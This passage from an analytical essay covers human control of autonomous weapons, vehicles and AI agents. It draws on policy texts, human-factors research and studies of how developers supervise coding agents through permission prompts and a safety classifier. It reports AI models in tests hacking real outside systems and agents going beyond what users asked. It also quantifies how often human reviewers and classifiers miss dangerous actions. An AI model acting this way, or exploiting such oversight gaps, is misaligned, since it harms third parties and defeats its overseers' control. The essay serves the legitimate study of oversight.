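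They also think that when harm occurs even though everyone has done their job properly, the leader still owes an explanation to the people affected, such as a student or a collaborator, but may not be to blame. Somebody then has to answer for the harm even if nobody could have prevented it, so this kind of responsibility is not evidence of control.

This paperwork could create an illusion of control. An organisation could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the results without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept this risk but reply that their account at least makes the illusion possible to identify. A proper agenda gives reasons rather than just a checklist, a proper inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and the principal remains answerable whether or not the paperwork is in order. They admit that anyone could still fall for the illusion despite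 these safeguards.

That reply is fair, but it relies on someone having the time and skill to tell a real inspection from a ritual one. A simpler test, based on the tracking condition, is whether the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does. Baum and colleagues also concede that the process demands a lot of attention and will fail if an organisation leaves the principal to manage alone. For high-risk agents that nobody can oversee in this way, they propose postponing deployment. Advance control therefore lets people do the work earlier and more slowly, but they still face the limits in the second claim.

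### Advance limits in policy

The 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC relies heavily on advance limits. Its controls on a weapon's parameters cover the type of target, the task, the area and duration of use, the size of the effects, and fail-safe mechanisms. People can put most of these, and the report's controls on the environment, in place before launch. But the report calls for combining these measures with human supervision, including the power to intervene "where necessary". Wood thinks limits set beforehand can be enough without supervision. The report's legal standard is that users must be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able to limit them as the laws of war require.

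The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Wood notes, it also requires that trained operators be able to understand an autonomous weapon easily, see its status, and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. The word "appropriate" allows people to exercise their judgement before launch instead of at each shot.

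Diplomats have discussed the same question since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their expert group moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states found the older phrase too political. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked in 2025 whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before a weapon selects and engages a target. The group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, still used the newer phrase.

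The wording changed again in the final week of talks. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the earlier version but could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

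States interpret this requirement differently. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the requirement should not mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wanted to leave the forms of control to each state, while Austria said humans must always remain in control. The agreed wording is therefore compatible with Wood's view but does not endorse it.

The drafting also exposed a weakness in advance control. According to the United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair changed a paragraph in the last week so that people need only be able to understand a system, because he said it is difficult to ensure that they do. Wood sets a higher standard, since a will-extending weapon needs a user who actually understands it.

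On 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

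Policy for AI agents has produced a more flexible limit called graduated autonomy. At first, a person must approve the agent's actions at many points, and the deployer removes some of these checkpoints as the agent proves reliable. Singapore's governance framework, for example, suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies.

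This is better than granting full autonomy at the start, but a good record can mislead. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1 out of 100 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. The record also has to come from work like the work the agent will do next. The US Army's confidence in Patriot's automatic mode, for instance, came from Scud attacks, not from operating among many friendly aircraft. A deployer who relaxes limits after a good record needs to be just as ready to tighten them when the job changes.

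### What advance limits depend on

Limits set in advance give people control only if the limits are correct, something enforces them, people revise them as they learn more, and the machine's surroundings stay within what those people foresaw. A person watching live can sometimes notice that one of these conditions has failed, but if nobody is watching, the machine keeps operating.

Enforcement failed in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models, which broke into real outside systems in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged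 this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

The tests relied on isolation from the outside world to make the models' actions harmless. The misconfiguration removed that isolation and also made the testers' instructions false, because the models had been told they could do no real harm when they could. A more cautious model might have provided a second safeguard by stopping when it saw signs of a real system, but these models did not. Meta and Google, like Anthropic, have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

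Wood's theory implies, sensibly, that the testers in the Anthropic incidents were not in control. They did not know what the models could reach, so they could not foresee the results, and the models were not extending the testers' will. But the testers presumably thought they were in control when the tests began. People who rely on advance limits can be wrong about whether they have control, which is a good reason to check the barriers independently before a test and to monitor the connections during it.

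California revised Waymo's limits on 11 November 2026, barring the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept serving city streets, where its cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

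The state's order changed where the whole fleet could drive but left the cars on city streets as autonomous as before. A regulator holds this kind of control, which is separate from the steering a driver does. It may be easier to exercise over a driverless fleet than over thousands of human drivers, who would each have to learn of a new rule and choose to obey it. A regulator can also restrict where cars drive before their software is repaired. By 30 November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

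The order came only after the cars had handled some situations badly, and those incidents could have ended worse. It also stopped every driverless freeway trip in the state, including the great majority that would have gone well. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. That average does not show how safely the cars handle a closed freeway. But if it is roughly right for freeways in general, and passengers switch to cars with human drivers, keeping Waymo off freeways could lead to more injuries.

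## What human supervisors can do, and what better interfaces change

When limits set in advance fail, a person watching the machine can sometimes step in. Whether that works depends on what that person can notice, understand and do in the time available. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and other systems, have measured such abilities since the 1940s.

### The ironies of automation

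Bainbridge (1983) described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly for process industries such as chemical plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operators. Operators must then watch for rare faults and take over when the computer can't handle a situation, which is often the hardest part of the job. A more advanced system may therefore depend more on its operator than a simple one does, while giving the operator less practice.

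Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer that engineers installed because it does the job better than a person. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has little basis for judging the results either.

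Bainbridge's 1983 paper is mostly argument rather than experiment, and computers have changed a great deal since then. But Strauch (2017), a review that borrows its title, *Ironies of Automation*, concluded that the problems it described remained unresolved three and a half decades later, despite the research and accident investigations in between.

### Attention and reaction time

Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In the best known, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported every double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, though they still caught most of them. Catching most faults is not enough if missing a single one can destroy a plant.

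Careful selection of supervisors helps somewhat. Puscas (2022) notes that some people are better at sustained attention than others in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that draws on interviews with eight experts. But even with selection and training, error rates rise the longer people spend on repetitive or supervisory work.

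Once operators notice a problem, they still have to understand it and act. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, collected figures on how long this takes. One industry guideline assumes that an operator can handle one high-priority alarm every ten minutes. In 2009, the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 lost all engine power after hitting a flock of birds and took two minutes to decide what to do before landing on the Hudson River. They were very experienced and had an excellent cockpit layout, so Johnsen and Park treat two minutes as an exceptional minimum for decisions under such pressure.

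The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to work out what was going on in an unfamiliar situation. One crew's experience can't establish the minimum time people need, and a driver can brake for a pedestrian in far less. Johnsen and Park treat driving separately because it is more structured, and their figures apply to making sense of unfamiliar situations like the crew's.

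People also seem to react more slowly when the machine does everything. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, partial automation and full automation in a simulated flying task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, but the person acting as pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Both levels of automation made tracking more accurate than manual control did, but people responded faster on a monitoring task when they made the final decision than when the computer did.

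Some failures develop too fast for anyone to respond. For faults that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge advises making the response automatic, however expensive that is. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the plant. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (Leins and Kaspersen, 2021) compares modern systems with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of nuclear attack was false. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, whereas many automated systems now act in milliseconds.

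### Awareness when the machine fails

Situation awareness takes time to build, because a person has to perceive what is there and understand what it means before they can predict what will happen next. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from a computer doesn't have that time to prepare.

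Johnsen and Park cite an analysis of 23 accidents involving supply ships for the oil and gas industry. In 13 of them, one cause was a failure to perceive what was there, which is the first step of awareness. These figures don't include voyages on which a crew missed something and nothing happened, so they can't show how much poor awareness raises the risk. The term "loss of awareness" can also merely redescribe an accident without explaining it. Johnsen and Park argue that loss of awareness usually points to poor design or too little time, and that investigators should not use it to blame the operator.

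A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared the same task at different degrees of automation (DOA). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) restates the meta-analysis's conclusions. In the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails.

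The meta-analysis measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance tended to improve (+0.51), while situation awareness (−0.29) and performance after a breakdown (−0.34) tended to fall. These averages show the direction of the effect but not its size, so a designer can't use them to predict how much worse a particular crew would do. Most participants were students, and only nine of the experiments tested how people did when they had to resume the task by hand.

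Studies of cars are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed on drivers' mental workload and how often they look away from the road.

### Trust and skill

The trade-off in the 2014 meta-analysis was strongest when designers went from automating information to automating choices, as when a hospital system that suggests a diagnosis also starts to recommend the treatment. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Six experiments are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A plausible explanation for the trade-off is that people have to think about the situation when they choose an action themselves,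 but may not when they approve a recommendation.

Automation bias also causes harm here, when someone follows a wrong recommendation or fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The meta-analysis counted both mistakes as signs of poor situation awareness, so its results can't distinguish misplaced trust from not knowing what was happening.

Evidence from accidents is also inconclusive. Puscas attributes the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 to a confusing display and too much trust in the Aegis system, whereas Bode and Watts conclude that the crew trusted it too little. The display may have caused both problems by leading the crew to believe incorrect information and overlook what was correct.

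Skill is the slowest of these losses. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. Bainbridge suggests that an expert who has only watched a screen for years may have become inexperienced again. However, the studies compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than following the same operators as they lost practice, so they are better evidence of the value of skill than of how fast it fades.

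Knowledge fades too, and some operators never acquire it. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

### What better interaction adds, and what it costs

A good interface can remove work that people never needed to do. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera", because their mission depended on the camera's view. Designers therefore concentrated on interfaces that let operators position the camera without directly controlling the aircraft's movements. But a simple display can also mislead. Many experts in the field think it hides a system's complexity without reducing it.

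Alarms compensate for poor attention, because operators don't have to keep watching a dial if a sound will alert them. Bainbridge considered them essential for rare faults, but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. Johnsen and Park cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, as an example of an accident with too many alarms and too much work. Control rooms don't always follow good practice. When Norway's petroleum safety regulator audited alarms in 2021 and 2022, it criticized all but one of the installations.

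Explanations can help a person decide when to distrust a machine. Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people took over from the system. But reading an explanation takes time that a crew in combat may not have, and a persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Even when a display shows an accurate probability that an object is a legitimate target, the operator still has to make the hard decision of whether that probability is high enough to attack. At 87%, 13 out of 100 such attacks would hit something else.

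Another reason for caution is that showing people what automation is doing may not help them supervise AI agents. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped when the automation controlled individual components. Their third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that took over the steps of a procedure, which is much closer to what an agent does.

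Designers can also give operators tasks such as looking for defined objects or responding to prompts to check the system. These tasks help operators stay alert but take time from other work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Training teaches operators what a machine can do and where it is weak. Simulators let them practise handling rare faults, but not faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies too. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they learn least on the job.

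One anonymous expert told Puscas that in command centres nothing happens for a long time and then suddenly something does, and that it is then difficult to make sense of the situation, "no matter how good the interface is". This is only one person's opinion, but it comes very close to the second claim.

An interface can improve results by reducing the operator's independence. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, imagines a targeting system whose testers wrongly reject a correct identification whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. If the designers remove that object from the display, the testers agree with the machine more often and accuracy rises. But the operators contribute less judgement of their own and might miss a real school bus.

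### How many actions one person can check

Suppose an AI agent takes 600 actions an hour and carefully checking each one takes 20 seconds. An operator who never pauses can make 180 checks an hour, which covers 30% of the actions. A better interface that halves the checking time to 10 seconds allows 360 checks, or 60%. If the next version of the agent takes 1,200 actions an hour, 360 checks again cover only 30%.

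The general formula, up to a maximum of 100%, is:

share checked = 3,600 ÷ (actions per hour × seconds per check)

To check all 600 actions, the operator would have only 6 seconds for each, or 3 seconds at the agent's doubled speed. An interface can shorten the time spent finding and reading information, but it probably can't shorten thinking time as much. Four people could check all 600 actions at 20 seconds each, but the job would take seven if each person worked only half of every hour to stay alert.

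Checking a random 30% of an agent's actions is a good way to learn its habits but a poor way to prevent a single disaster. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times in an hour, the operator has about a 97% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the agent deletes a database once, the operator has a 30% chance of checking that action, and the check has to come before the deletion to prevent it.

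Selective alerts can do much better than random checks. Suppose 6 of the 600 actions are harmful, and an alert system flags 60 actions, including 5 of the harmful ones. Random checks would find fewer than two harmful actions an hour on average. With the alerts, the operator can check every flagged action in 20 minutes and may catch all five. The work is also less tedious, because one in 12 flagged actions is harmful, compared with one in 100 of all actions.

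The sixth harmful action is still among the unflagged ones. If the operator spends the other 40 minutes checking 120 of the 540 unflagged actions at random, the chance of finding it is about 22%. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the system flags 600 actions an hour, and the operator can check only 30% of them. Selective alerts let one person supervise much more activity, but there is still a limit, and the person now depends on the alert system to flag the right actions.

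### Evidence that supervision can work

Some researchers think the pessimistic findings come from laboratory tasks that are too simple. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator with different degrees of automation. As automation increased, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

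Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment simulated a stuck valve in the plant while the computer support kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself fails. The awareness test covered which measurements were important, not their current values. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect on failures.

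These are good objections to the conclusion that the trade-off disappears in real control rooms. Even so, professional crews here seem to have coped with plant faults just as well when the computer did more. That result is useful because plants have faults much more often than well-made support systems do.

Railway signalling is a similar example. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that the highest level of automation gave the lowest perceived workload in both normal and disrupted conditions, and the most consistent performance. They also saw much benefit in a middle level, which might be cheaper and simpler.

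Johnsen and Park consider aviation the leading example of good human factors design. They report that airlines in IATA, an industry association that covers 82% of air traffic, had no hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond repair) in 2012 or 2017. They credit much of this to usable cockpits and a culture in which crews can report honest mistakes without punishment. Two good years aren't enough to tell how much each of these contributed, and flights also rely on two trained pilots and air traffic controllers. Still, the record shows that people can supervise highly automated machines very safely when an industry invests in design, training and staff.

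*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that the field too often treats variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate, even though many of its solutions depend on people's ability to adapt. The decision to land on the Hudson River is an example, since no automatic system made it.

None of this contradicts the second claim. Good design has made supervision work where people have enough time to respond, where machines do fairly familiar things, and where alarms show where the problem is.

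### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

The arithmetic above assumes that the operator's last check of the day is as good as the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents erodes the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires.

The position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reviews other research and reports no experiment of its own. Some of the studies, on people who use AI for their own work, link long use of automated systems to weaker skills, less critical thinking and less vigilance. One study of essay writers found reduced brain connectivity among those who used a language model. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this finding initial evidence. In the studies of supervision, experienced developers who oversaw coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct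 if it passed its tests. Users also described growing tired of approving one request after another.

This evidence suggests that supervision itself damages people's ability to supervise, which fits Bainbridge's argument. But the essay writers were not supervising an agent, and the developers may have taken shortcuts to save time without losing any skill. To test the idea directly, researchers could follow the same overseers for months, count the planted errors they catch, and compare the results with those of people who do the work by hand.

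Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a feedback loop as a potential risk, though they don't document a complete case. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more such summaries, which would make overseers even less careful. The mechanism is credible because people can approve a summary without checking it carefully.

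They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as the work goes on. That shows the job is harder, not that people can't learn to do it. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can by itself cure the fatigue of long sessions. They therefore want both developers and employers to act:

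- **Friction:** overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Fewer decisions:** agents ask for approval only where human judgement matters and group related actions for review, while software checks the rest.
- **Monitoring of overseers:** employers watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and plant known errors to see whether people catch them.
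- **Practice:** overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Scheduling:** employers enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and share long jobs among several people.
- **Role design:** overseers have the right expertise, do not benefit from approving the work, and face no targets that reward speed over care.

Most of these measures take time. If an overseer spends 10 seconds recording a view before each 20-second check, they can make 120 checks an hour instead of 180, and cover 20% of the agent's actions instead of 30%. The extra care could easily be worthwhile for a few serious decisions, but not for hundreds of routine ones.

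Planting errors for overseers to find is probably the most useful proposal, because it measures what they catch instead of how busy they look. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who see artificial failures may stop trusting the system. Employers could reduce that risk by explaining the practice beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that monitoring overseers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that overseers may learn to satisfy the measurements without supervising any better.

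### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the rules. The text that the European Commission publishes also requires that overseers be able to:

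- remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts.

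A person can meet some of these demands fairly easily. Almost anyone can press a stop button if they notice the problem in time and the machine can stop safely. A recruiter who reviews an AI system's assessments of 20 applicants a day has time to interpret each one and override it if needed. But if the system assessed 600 applicants an hour and each careful check took 20 seconds, the recruiter could carefully check at most 30% of them.

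Article 14 requires a design that enables people to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require that they resist it. A recruiter may know about the bias and still accept a confident recommendation at the end of a long day. A company might therefore satisfy the wording with warnings and training while its overseers kept missing errors. Testing overseers with planted errors would reveal this, but the article does not specify how many they must catch.

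Companies can also slow the machine down. Bainbridge argued that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make those decisions at a rate and by methods that people can follow, even when that is less efficient. The agent in the example would then take 180 actions an hour instead of 600.

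## How people supervise AI coding agents

Slowing an agent to a pace people can follow removes much of the reason for using one. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

Coding agents write and change software, run commands and fetch material from the internet while a developer supervises. They are a good test of both claims because the same product can run with or without a person approving each step. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and so has an interest in the answer.

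### Permission prompts and auto mode

A permission prompt stops the agent before it acts, shows the user the action and waits for a yes or no. The action is often a shell command, a line of text that makes the computer do something such as install a program or delete a folder. The user makes the decision but may have little information to base it on. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in working products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The same paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved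 both).

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. A fast filter checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, and errs on the side of blocking.
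3. If the filter objects, the classifier reasons through the same information and decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old copies of the code), and the agent tries to delete copies it found on a shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

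In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted.

Auto mode moves the user from "in the loop" to "on the loop". On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

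### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Users could turn off the prompts long before that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

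In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users still oversee the agent, but they now do it by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. If that is right, it modestly supports the first claim, because the agent does more by itself while the user keeps steering it.

There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people found the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. And users who have turned off the prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, because they are no longer asked to approve or refuse each action. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean more correction overall. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between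 August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. These answers suggest that interrupting gives developers real control over the direction of the work, but they are weaker evidence that developers control whether the agent does something dangerous.

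Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy compensated with other precautions. These developers more often approved actions without a close look, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review can't replace checking the agent's actions, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace of it in the code.

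Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. That doesn't mean awareness makes people careless, and all these figures are self-reported. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be sensible.

In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 48% of 107 developers said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which researchers call approval fatigue.

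### The planted command

The best evidence for auto mode is an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded how the tester responded.

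The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column is the more interesting one. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them, or 5%. If every tester had served as a second check behind the classifier, the total stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. People and the classifier apparently did not have complementary strengths here, and adding the person back would have achieved almost nothing. (A person who saw only a few prompts a day might look at each one harder, which the experiment did not test.)

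Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits the older findings on attention. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers were already missing five out of six dangerous commands near the start. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people and doesn't directly show any one person tiring.

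Weaknesses in the design probably make people look worse at supervising agents than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so some testers may have had good reason to be less careful. However, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

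Anthropic was also testing its own product, a week before making it the default. The result depends on which dangerous commands the testers and the classifier faced, and the classifier might catch fewer than 89% of commands that are less clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier figure from real cases, 17% missed, suggests that it would catch somewhat fewer. Still, these problems would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

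Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. The company had a model grade the harm in each session that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

These are shares of flagged sessions only. If, hypothetically, the systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, a slightly lower rate for manual approval. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm is possible.

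### Plans and single commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents before starting a job. Rejection rates don't measure how well people judge, so this gap doesn't show that they judge plans better. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would reject 0.5% of prompts, and a 3% rate would look too high. The evidence that people approve things they should refuse comes from the experiment with the planted command, and Anthropic has no similar experiment with planted mistakes in plans.

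People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design or realising on reading the plan that they asked for the wrong thing. Still, the 39% figure shows that people engage with plans and often want to change them, which is evidence that they control the direction of the work. Developers likewise told Wu and colleagues that they interrupt mostly to direct the work.

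A plausible reason for the difference is that developers reviewing a plan judge whether it matches what they want, which they know better than any classifier does. To review a shell command, they have to predict a technical effect, often in the middle of other work. Planning also comes early, when changing course takes little effort. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand and planned with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the results.

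*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of planning. It had 48 people supervise agents that operate websites, and compared four strategies that differed in how people and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people who had used a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. The choice of strategy affected how many problems people encountered more reliably than it affected their ability to fix them.

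The study is small, but it fits the second claim well. A better way of working together reduced mistakes more than it improved people's ability to catch one in progress. Participants' accounts suggested that whether they stepped in depended partly on recognising that a risky moment needed their judgement. Plans have another weakness, because approving one gives people control over the work only as far as the agent follows it.

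### When the machine asks and the person says yes

Anthropic's classifier usually blocks an action without asking anyone. A gentler design would have the classifier flag risky actions and let the user decide. Yan (2026) tested a very similar design in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background.

They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, including reading bank transactions, posting publicly that the user was travelling and buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three designs:

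| Design | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks the person about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

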